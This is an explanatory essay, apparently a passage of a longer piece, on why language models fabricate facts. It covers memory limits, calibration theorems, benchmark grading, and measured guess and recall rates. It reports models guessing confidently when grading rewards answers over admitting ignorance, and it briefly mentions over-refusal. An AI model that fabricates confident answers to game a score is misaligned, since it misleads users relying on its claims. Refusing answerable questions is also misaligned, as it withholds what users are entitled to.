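A learner that avoids mistakes by storing 48 facts exactly and declining every other question must also recognise which questions it can answer. Wang and colleagues supply this information without using the learner's memory, and note that it would otherwise take up space there. There are so many ways to choose 48 questions from 5,000 that recording one choice takes about 387 bits, more than twice the 160 bits that hold the answers.

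Guo and Li study this problem by itself. They treat judging whether a statement is a known fact as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Computer scientists have worked on membership testing for decades because many programs need a quick check that uses little memory.

The best-known solution is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. Suppose a filter has a row of 16 bits, all set to 0, and two hash functions. Each hash function is a fixed formula that turns any text into a position in the row. To add the statement "Paris is the capital of France", a program calculates its two positions, say 3 and 11, and sets those bits to 1. Adding a second fact sets bits 6 and 14. To check a statement, the program calculates its two positions and reads those bits. If either bit is 0, nobody has added that statement, and the filter rejects it.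 If both are 1, the filter accepts it.

This filter never rejects a stored fact, but it sometimes accepts a statement that nobody stored. A false statement whose positions are 3 and 14 would pass, because two different facts have set those bits. The more facts a program adds to the same row, the more false statements get through.

In 1978 Larry Carter and colleagues proved that any filter of this kind needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per stored fact if it accepts all the stored facts and a share q of everything else. This minimum doesn't depend on the length of the statements, because the filter doesn't contain them.

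### The same score for facts and some falsehoods

A language model can express degrees of confidence, so Guo and Li let the learner give each statement a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. They use the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no question, which for a statement with score x is −ln x if the statement is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. They assume that the facts are selected at random from a far larger collection of plausible statements, and that training includes every fact and no errors.

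Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of non-facts. This quantity, which measured the bits wasted by imperfect predictions in the coding problem, is here the number of bits needed to make the scores of facts differ from the scores that other statements get by default.

They then work out which scores make the best use of a limited memory. Every fact gets the same high score. Most false statements get zero, but a share q of them gets the same score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, as in a filter.

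The loss function keeps the learner from forgetting any fact, because the loss would be infinite if a true statement got a score of zero. Every fact must therefore score above zero. The learner uses its memory to rule out false statements, but it cannot tell the remaining false statements from facts. It could give these statements a cautious, middling score only by giving the facts that score too.

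If facts and non-facts count equally in training, the score with the lowest loss for this mixed group is 1/(1 + q). The table shows the result for Edda Lorne, who has 22,319 false birth dates.

| Memory per fact | False statements accepted | False birth dates accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 2 | about 11,160 | 67% |
| 5 bits | 1 in 32 | about 697 | 97% |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | about 22 | 99.9% |

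With more memory, the learner accepts fewer false dates but gives them higher scores. Even at 10 bits per fact, when it rejects 99.9 per cent of false statements, a learner that picked one of the accepted dates at random would usually be wrong. A small error rate per statement can still produce many fabrications when a question has thousands of plausible wrong answers. (The theorem concerns judging statements, while an assistant writes them. Adam Kalai and colleagues have proved a connection between the two kinds of error.)

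The high scores depend on the assumption that facts and non-facts count equally. If training instead presented all 22,320 dates equally often, the best score for an accepted date at 5 bits per fact would be about 0.14 per cent. The learner still could not distinguish the true date from 697 false ones, but its confidence would be appropriately low. Limited memory therefore explains why the learner confuses some falsehoods with facts, and the weight training gives to recognising facts explains why it is confident about those falsehoods.

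### Why a stricter threshold does not help

With the ideal scores, having a model assert only statements that score above a threshold, such as 95 per cent, cannot remove the errors without losing the facts, because the accepted falsehoods have exactly the same score as the facts. Any threshold high enough to reject those falsehoods also rejects every fact.

A learner could instead use its memory differently from the start and give up on some of the facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, calculate how much this could help. If the scores carry R bits of information per fact and the learner accepts a share a of the facts, then the share q of false statements that it accepts is at least

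q ≥ 2^(−(R + h(a)) / a)

The function h is the same entropy as in the rate-distortion formula. At 5 bits per fact, the limits are as follows.

| Facts accepted | False statements accepted, at least | False birth dates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 32 | about 697 |
| 90% | 1 in 67 | about 331 |
| 50% | 1 in 4,096 | about 5 |
| 25% | 1 in 10 million | almost none |

Guo and Li describe a filter that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible trade-off when the number of facts is large, but it is too slow for practical use. A learner that gave up three-quarters of its facts could therefore avoid nearly all fabrications about birth dates without extra memory.

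For a question with a fixed number of plausible answers, a learner with limited memory can make fabrications as rare as its developers like, provided they accept enough forgetting. This weakens the claim that limited memory makes fabrication inevitable. Guo and Li prove that a learner needs unlimited memory to accept no false statements, unless it also rejects every fact, but their result applies as the number of possible false statements grows without limit. A small memory produces many confident errors when it is combined with pressure to recognise every fact.

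The table also shows that recognising the last tenth of the facts more than doubles the number of false birth dates accepted as true.

### Networks trained to recognise facts

Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. These had two layers and between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and any other string of that length was a non-fact. At every training step, a network scored all the facts and an equal number of newly drawn non-facts. Guo and Li also varied how much the facts counted in the loss.

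The networks gave most non-facts low scores, but a visible group of non-facts scored as high as the facts. The networks' scores carried about 12 per cent more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for the same losses, so the networks used their memory fairly efficiently. In one run with equal weights, the scores carried 1.81 bits per fact, against a minimum of 1.61. An ideal learner at that minimum would give about a third of all non-facts the same score as the facts.

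When Guo and Li increased the weight on facts, the networks recognised facts more confidently and accepted many more non-facts. With a low weight, the scores for facts and non-facts spread out instead of clustering at one high value. Guo and Li attribute the spread to the design of the network, but a lower weight on facts also reduces the pressure towards high scores. They suggest that developers put more emphasis on rejecting false statements during training.

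A second test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained LoRA adapters to recognise 10,000 numbers of 13 digits. These were random ID numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue in others. To make each false ISBN look genuine, a program combined the first four digits of a real one with eight random digits and a valid check digit.

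In all 12 runs, the scores carried 14 to 22 per cent more information than the minimum. The ISBN runs did no better than the runs with random numbers, even though the model had probably learned something about ISBNs in pretraining. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. In one ISBN run, the scores carried 3.44 bits per number, which at this level of efficiency means accepting roughly one false ISBN in eight.

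These adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable weight. The small transformers stored about 2 bits per weight, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li measured with invented biographies. An adapter's weight count is therefore a poor estimate of how much it has stored about a set of facts, which also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the adapter ranks in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

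The two tests are good evidence that trained networks make the kind of error the theorem predicts. They are weaker evidence about assistants, because the researchers trained the networks specifically to judge statements, using labelled examples of false ones. Pretraining has no such labels. A model learns to give unlikely continuations a low probability, which resembles rejecting them, but its loss also rewards it for spreading probability over many dates when it is unsure. This leaves unexplained why a model would then answer confidently, though post-training may be part of the reason.

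### How far the assumptions hold

Both theories assume that facts follow no pattern, so one fact can't be used to work out another. That is nearly true of birth dates, case numbers and page numbers, but not of much else that people ask about. For example, if a model has stored that Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, it doesn't need to store separately that Carol is Alice's grandmother.

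Xu and colleagues add rules of this kind to the theory. Rules save memory, but they also take some up. If the learner accepts every arbitrary fact, the budget in their model is

bits for rules + bits for remembering which examples were in the training set + (number of arbitrary facts) × log₂(1/q) ≤ total memory

Suppose a model has 10 million bits of memory and a million arbitrary facts to store. If it uses all its memory for the facts, it has 10 bits per fact and accepts at least one in 1,024 false statements as true. If rules take up half the memory, it has 5 bits per fact and accepts at least one in 32. A model could therefore become better at reasoning but worse at telling facts from falsehoods, unless it also became larger.

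To test this, Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on chains of invented relations. They varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the 24,704 arbitrary facts and the number of training examples fixed. They then set the threshold at the lowest score of any true fact, so that every true fact passed, and counted the false statements that also passed. At a given size, networks that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false statements than networks with fewer rules to learn. Larger networks accepted fewer, and with enough capacity the number fell to zero.

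This threshold is harsh because one badly learned fact can lower it enough for many falsehoods to pass. But the errors fell to zero in larger networks, which supports the idea that a shortage of memory caused them.

The theory of Guo and Li also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. This holds for questions about dates, names and citations, but not for a question about which of two teams won a match, where one bit records the answer. In further tests on small transformers, Guo and Li increased the share of true statements from 0.3 per cent to 3 and then 30 per cent, and confident false acceptances appeared at every level. With equal weights, the gap above the theoretical minimum was 12 per cent at the first two levels and 40 per cent at the third, so the theory's predictions became less accurate once facts were common.

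A harder problem is that nobody knows how much memory a commercial model gives to each rare fact. Picking Edda Lorne's date out of 22,320 possible dates takes 14.4 bits. If a model gave her date that much memory or somewhat more, it would have few or no false dates to confuse with hers, and any remaining error would need another explanation. Guo and Li argue that the real amount is much smaller than the total number of parameters suggests, because training methods discourage pure memorization and common patterns take priority over rare facts. Their argument is plausible and fits the frequency thresholds that Pan and colleagues found in small models, but it relies on what training should do and has not been tested by measuring a large model.

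The theory also treats all facts as equally important, whereas a real model stores common facts more reliably than rare ones. If the theory included this difference, it would predict that a model can mistake many falsehoods about obscure people for facts, but almost none about famous people.

All three theoretical papers support letting models look up facts in documents. If their explanation is right, a cautious training objective should also help, even without more memory, because it lets the model give up on some facts.

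### One cause or every cause

*Do You Remember?*, from July 2026, makes a much broader claim. Its general law of hallucination also covers errors in human recall and the varied pictures of image generators. The paper writes the law as

hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C)

where F is the number of outputs consistent with the compressed version and C is meant to capture how much information the compression preserved. The paper calls C the compression loss but defines it as mutual information, so a high C means that little was lost. Mutual information is also a number of bits, which can be far greater than 1, so the formula makes sense only if C is first turned into a fraction.

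Its prediction that models fabricate more about rare things agrees with much of the evidence on capacity. But other explanations can make the same prediction, since rare facts are also harder to learn and recall. The paper's own experiments measure how well a decoder can rebuild compressed images of faces and skin, and none of them counts false statements by a language model.

The formula also counts harmless differences in wording as separate outputs, so a model that has stored a birth date perfectly but can phrase it in fifty ways would have a high F. It has no term for declining to answer. In Guo and Li's theory, by contrast, two learners with the same memory can make very different numbers of false claims, depending on how many facts each rejects.

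Wang and colleagues present lossy storage as one separable cause of factual errors, not as a complete theory of hallucination. Conflicting evidence, outdated knowledge, the way a program picks tokens, poor calibration and pressure to follow instructions can also lead to false answers. They also found that errors increased with the number of facts even when all the facts were in the prompt and the model did not need to recall them from its weights.

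Their narrower claim is easier to test. If lossy storage causes an error, the model should answer more accurately when it has fewer facts to store or more memory for them. If a model gives a false answer about a fact that we can show is stored in its weights, the error has some other cause. Under the broader claim of *Do You Remember?*, even that error would have to count as lossy decompression.

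## Why some models guess and others decline

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, none of which is in the autumn, when Kalai was born. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the main rival to the compression account. The paper traces fabrications to the statistics of pretraining and to how developers grade models, and its argument would hold even for a model with unlimited memory.

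The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that its weights did not strongly favor any one date. It still answered each time, although the instructions had invited it to decline.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match what happens. For example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain. This is a modest standard, since someone who quotes the annual average every morning also meets it.

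In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) apply the idea of calibration to generated text. They call a model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. They count differently worded statements with the same meaning as the same statement. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two had well-calibrated word probabilities but mostly wrote gibberish, so word-level calibration is little evidence of factual accuracy.

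Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because its loss rewards accurate probabilities. In a paper first released in 2023, Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must fabricate certain kinds of facts at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

### An example with birthdays

Suppose a training text consists of 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. 800 sentences cover 100 well-known people, with eight sentences each, and the other 200 cover 200 people who appear once each.

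Alan Turing found a way to estimate how likely it is that another sentence from the same source would be about a new person, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one of the 1,000 sentences at random and treat it as the next one, its subject will be missing from the other 999 only if that person appeared once, which happens 20 per cent of the time. About 20 per cent of further sentences should therefore be about people who are not in the training text.

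About a fifth of a calibrated model's birthday sentences will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nothing in the training text hints at the right dates, so 364 out of 365 of those sentences will be false, which is about 20 per cent of all its birthday sentences.

The theorem uses the 200 people who appear once only to estimate how much is missing. The model might reproduce all 200 birthdays correctly, and its false statements would then be about other people, so the theorem does not need to assume that the model's memory is limited.

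A model could avoid every error by repeating its 1,000 training sentences and writing nothing else. It would then give zero probability to sentences that make up a fifth of real text, so it would be badly calibrated. The theorem allows for this by subtracting miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training text,

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

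where n is the number of training documents. This version assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

The third term makes this formula useless for birthdays. With one true date for every 364 false ones, it comes to 0.82, which is far more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from. The theorem suits facts with vastly more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Kalai and colleagues later proved a tighter version, which also covers questions and the reply "I don't know":

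error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with a real answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million birthday examples, s at 20 per cent and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. They also proved that some calibrated learner can keep the rate to about 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound could not be raised much.

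In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on simple word-sequence models and small transformers. The models fabricated more when a larger share of facts appeared only once in the training data. Fabrication fell by up to 40 per cent when the researchers deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples.

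### Where the theorem leaves room for lost detail

The theorem does not explain why a model would fabricate facts that appear several times in its training text. False citations are among the best-known fabrications, yet few article titles appear only once, because authors and publishers advertise their work. Kalai and Vempala conclude that false citations must have another cause, and they suggest limited capacity as a possibility. Even a model with far more parameters than there are articles has to use those parameters for many other things.

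In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, a small model failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times. The compression account explains this better than the birthday theorem, which would not predict an error on a fact seen 507 times. But more memory would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 with a birthday that was never in its training text. Both accounts predict errors on rare facts, so they are hard to tell apart by looking at errors alone.

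### From judging statements to writing them

The 2025 paper derives its results from a comparison between writing a true statement and recognising one. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a judge of statements. If there are |E| possible false statements, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. They then test the judge on a mixture. Half of the test statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half are false ones picked evenly. If m is the judge's error rate, then

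fabrication rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of true statements.

Suppose, for example, that the judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10 per cent of what it writes.

Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects true statements that make up 30 per cent of real text. The statements it accepts make up the other 70 per cent. In a calibrated model they also make up 70 per cent of the output, so the remaining 30 per cent consists of rejected statements. Nearly all of these are false, because there are few true statements and each rejected one has a very low probability.

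The model fabricates about 40 per cent of the time in total, which is twice the judge's overall error rate, m. The judge got 10 per cent of one half of the test wrong and 30 per cent of the other half, so m is 20 per cent.

In this inequality, δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that the judge accepts and the share of real text that it accepts. Pretraining tends to close this gap. If accepted statements made up 70 per cent of real text but only 60 per cent of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the model's loss. Successful training should leave no such easy improvement.

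The model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability for a person it has never encountered. Each probability is then just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. Therefore m is one half, and the inequality requires a fabrication rate of at least 99.7 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

The inequality doesn't depend on why the judge fails. A judge may fail because the fact never appeared in training, because the memory is too small to separate facts from falsehoods, as in Guo and Li's theory, or because the model is badly suited to the task. Lost detail is therefore one of several ways a pretrained model can reach a high fabrication rate.

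### Why this does not make fabrication inevitable

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, which some writers have drawn from results like these, that language models will always fabricate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else, without ever fabricating. It would predict text very poorly, so δ would be large and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero.

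The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models that have kept their calibration. Post-training can reduce this calibration by moving probability from the 365 dates to "I don't know", a sentence people rarely write in biographies. Both papers reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The chart is consistent with the theory, but calibration over four options differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

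### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. For example, a random guess at an unknown birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

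With a penalty for errors, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) × penalty

To make guessing pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). The table gives the average points for a guess under four penalties. (For a threshold of 75 per cent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
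|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In a review of ten popular tests, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has another language model rate each response, but its instructions may still lead that model to score a fair answer containing a fabrication above an honest "I don't know". School examinations have the same problem, and some, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers.

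Kalai and colleagues propose that each question in the main tests state a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then answer or decline based on the threshold, and testers could check whether its error rate follows that threshold. They argue that adding tests for fabrication would do little as long as the better-known tests reward guessing.

### Objections to the grading argument

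Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, writing in *The Conversation* in September 2025, objected to the remedy more than to the diagnosis. He argued that people would abandon an assistant that often admitted ignorance, and that estimating confidence for every answer would take more computing than a free consumer service can afford. Setting a confidence threshold in the instructions helps with the first problem, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one. It doesn't address the cost, and it works only if the model can estimate its own confidence well enough to follow the instruction.

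Another weakness is that the paper proves what an ideal test-taker would do, but includes no experiment showing that fabrications fall when a developer changes the grading. Public tests influence which version of a model developers release and which rewards they use in post-training, but developers don't usually train on the tests themselves. Nobody outside the companies can see how strong the tests' influence is.

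Kalai and colleagues point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

### How often current models guess

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, has run a test that penalizes errors. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. The revised test has 3,000 questions, all with open answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

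Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining. The "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partly right answers, so it measures how often a model guesses when it fails to answer correctly. A model with a rate of 50 per cent gives wrong answers to half of the questions it fails to answer correctly, but those wrong answers may be a small share of the whole test.

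The table gives results that Artificial Analysis published in late October 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and on its leaderboard. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and the guess rate, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its guess rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Net score |
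|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra's guess rate was also 50 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, put the rate of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59 per cent and ranked its accuracy second to Claude Fable 5.2's. At that rate, if GPT-6.2 Astra got two-thirds of the questions right, it got about a fifth wrong.

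Opus 5.5's share of correct answers was 17 percentage points higher than Argon's, but it also gave about eight times as many wrong answers. If lost detail determined how much a model fabricates, Argon should have given more wrong answers, because it could answer fewer of the questions.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of what the weights hold, because Argon may have declined questions it could have answered, and some of Opus's correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, the results don't fit the simple view. If Argon's weights held fewer of the facts than Opus's, it lost more detail but fabricated less, and if they held just as many, the same loss produced an eighth as many false answers.

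An earlier pair of Google models shows the same thing on the original question set. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 per cent and a guess rate of 88 per cent. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* reported an accuracy of 50 per cent and a guess rate of 15 per cent for the newer model. Accuracy hardly changed, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 40 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent. Google has not published what it changed, so the drop in wrong answers can't be credited to any one method, but storing more facts would have raised accuracy.

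Small models can also have low guess rates. The lowest on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in early September 2026 was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, such a model can store very few obscure facts. A low guess rate alone is not much of an achievement, since a program that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero.

The guess rate also depends on the questions. Argon's fell from 15 per cent on the original set to 4 per cent on the revised one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51 to 50 per cent. Some of Argon's answers on the original set may have been marked wrong because the questions were faulty.

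### A leaderboard that charges for errors

This test now counts towards a widely followed ranking, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended. The Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding wrong guesses.

With these weights, guessing can lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest. For one question in every hundred, it then guesses instead of declining, with 50 per cent confidence. Its accuracy rises by half a point on average, which adds 0.05 to its index score, but its guess rate rises from zero to about 1 per cent, which subtracts 0.05. The two changes cancel out, so guessing with any lower confidence would reduce the score.

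The same index gives 10 per cent of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions on which only correct answers count. To get the highest total, a developer would need a model that guesses on one test and holds back on the other. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question because a model otherwise has no way to determine which behaviour will score better. The large differences between leading models in late 2026 suggest that developers have made different choices about when models should guess, though differences in how well the models detect their own ignorance could also contribute.

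### Signals that a name is familiar

A model can decline selectively only if something inside it distinguishes what it can answer from what it can't. An image decoder has nothing like this, so no program could have marked the doubtful numbers in the faulty Xerox scans.

Language models carry information about whether they know an answer. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that they could train a model to estimate, before answering, whether it would get a question right, although the estimates were less reliable on new kinds of question. Kalai and Vempala cite this and similar work as consistent with their theorem. A model trained only to predict text will write a plausible birthday even if its internal activity reveals that the date is a guess, because a plausible birthday usually comes next.

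In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described part of the mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity down into features, which are patterns they could link to particular concepts. One group of features promotes replies such as "I don't know" and is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group.

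When the team asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switched off the model's default of declining, and it answered "basketball". For Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the default stayed on and the model declined. The team then artificially activated the features for a known answer while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he played chess. The intervention changed these features but not the facts in the weights, so the finding is stronger than a correlation.

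The mechanism can fail without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The team attributes this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. Bojie Li similarly found that models often recognise a well-known thing but cannot give its founding year, so familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether a model can recall a particular fact about it.

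In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They identified directions in the models' activity that separated known from unknown films, cities, songs and athletes. Pushing the activity along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about famous subjects or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers had found the directions in the pretrained version, which had not yet been taught to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response.

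Both studies show that a model's response to a gap in its knowledge can change while its stored facts stay the same, but neither shows how large commercial models handle most questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model, and the Anthropic team reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether declining escapes the memory limit

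Declining changes how a model responds when it lacks a fact, and it can also change the best way to use the model's limited memory. It does not increase the number of facts the model can store.

In the example by Wang and colleagues with 5,000 questions and 160 bits of memory, the learner that stored every fact coarsely got the most right answers, about 845. If each of its 4,155 errors lost a point, it would score −3,310. A learner that stored 48 facts exactly and declined the rest would score 48, provided it could recognise those 48 questions. Grading that counts only right answers therefore favours the kind of memory that produces the most false answers.

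A model also needs memory to recognise which questions it can answer, but recognising familiar names takes less memory than keeping a record of every stored fact, because one name covers many facts. Suppose a model holds six details about a person and spends 5 bits on each item it has to recognise. Recording the name once takes 5 bits, while recording all six details separately takes 30. Recording only the name saves memory but leads to errors like the Karpathy one, where the model recognises the name but lacks the detail.

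A model with too little memory for the facts it has seen must therefore make some kind of mistake about them. It can make false statements or decline questions whose answers it could have stored, or even has stored. Guo and Li show that some falsehoods can score as high as facts, so a threshold added afterwards won't always separate them. A better signal improves the tradeoff between false statements and declined questions. With a perfect signal, the model would decline only when it would have been wrong, but it would still lack the forgotten facts.

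The value of this trade depends on how much harm an error does. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5 beats both Gemini models in the table because it answers the most questions correctly. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it falls behind Carbon and stays just ahead of Argon. With a penalty of three, its score would drop to about 13, against 42 for Argon and 44 for Carbon. The last comparison is the relevant one for someone checking medical doses, while someone looking for leads to verify may prefer the model that answers more.

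Declining too often also has drawbacks, as Claude Sonnet 4's many refusals in Bojie Li's study suggest. If a model declines to give a fact it has stored, that fact is as unavailable to the user as one it never stored.

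## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can answer a question wrongly because its weights lack the fact, or because they store it in a form that the model fails to recall when asked that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls the first an encoding failure and the second a recall failure. Lossy compression directly explains only encoding failures, but recall failures caused most of the errors in the best models tested.

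### Testing storage and recall separately

Researchers at Google Research and the Technion in Israel collected 2,150 facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. One fact, from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the group with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten tasks for each fact.

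Two of the tasks test whether a model has stored a fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. The other uses nearly the same text but ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. The typical passage is 100 words long. Both tasks resemble pretraining, which gives a model the best chance of producing a fact it has stored.

Four tasks test knowledge by asking questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians, once in the article's wording and once in everyday language. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

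Each model attempted every task eight times. A fact counts as stored if the model gets at least one of the two storage tasks right in more than half of its attempts. It counts as known only if the model answers each of the four questions correctly in more than half of its attempts. The team also repeated the questions with thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. The storage tests exclude thinking so that a model can't work out the answer step by step from other facts.

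The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

### Results for 13 models

The next table gives the percentage of facts in each profile.

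| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
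| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 had stored 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 per cent. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent of all the facts despite having stored them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26 per cent. Thinking reduced these figures to 12 and 11 per cent.

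The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, made most of its errors on facts it had not stored, as the compression account would predict. Failures to store a fact became much rarer as models grew.

Part of the gap between storage and knowledge comes from the definitions, because a model needs only one success to show storage but four to show knowledge. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task, it would appear to store 99 per cent of the facts and know only 66 per cent. Real results are not independent, but requiring a model to pass every question does lower the scores. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for about 65 per cent. Someone who asked only direct questions would therefore see about half as many recall failures as the main figure suggests.

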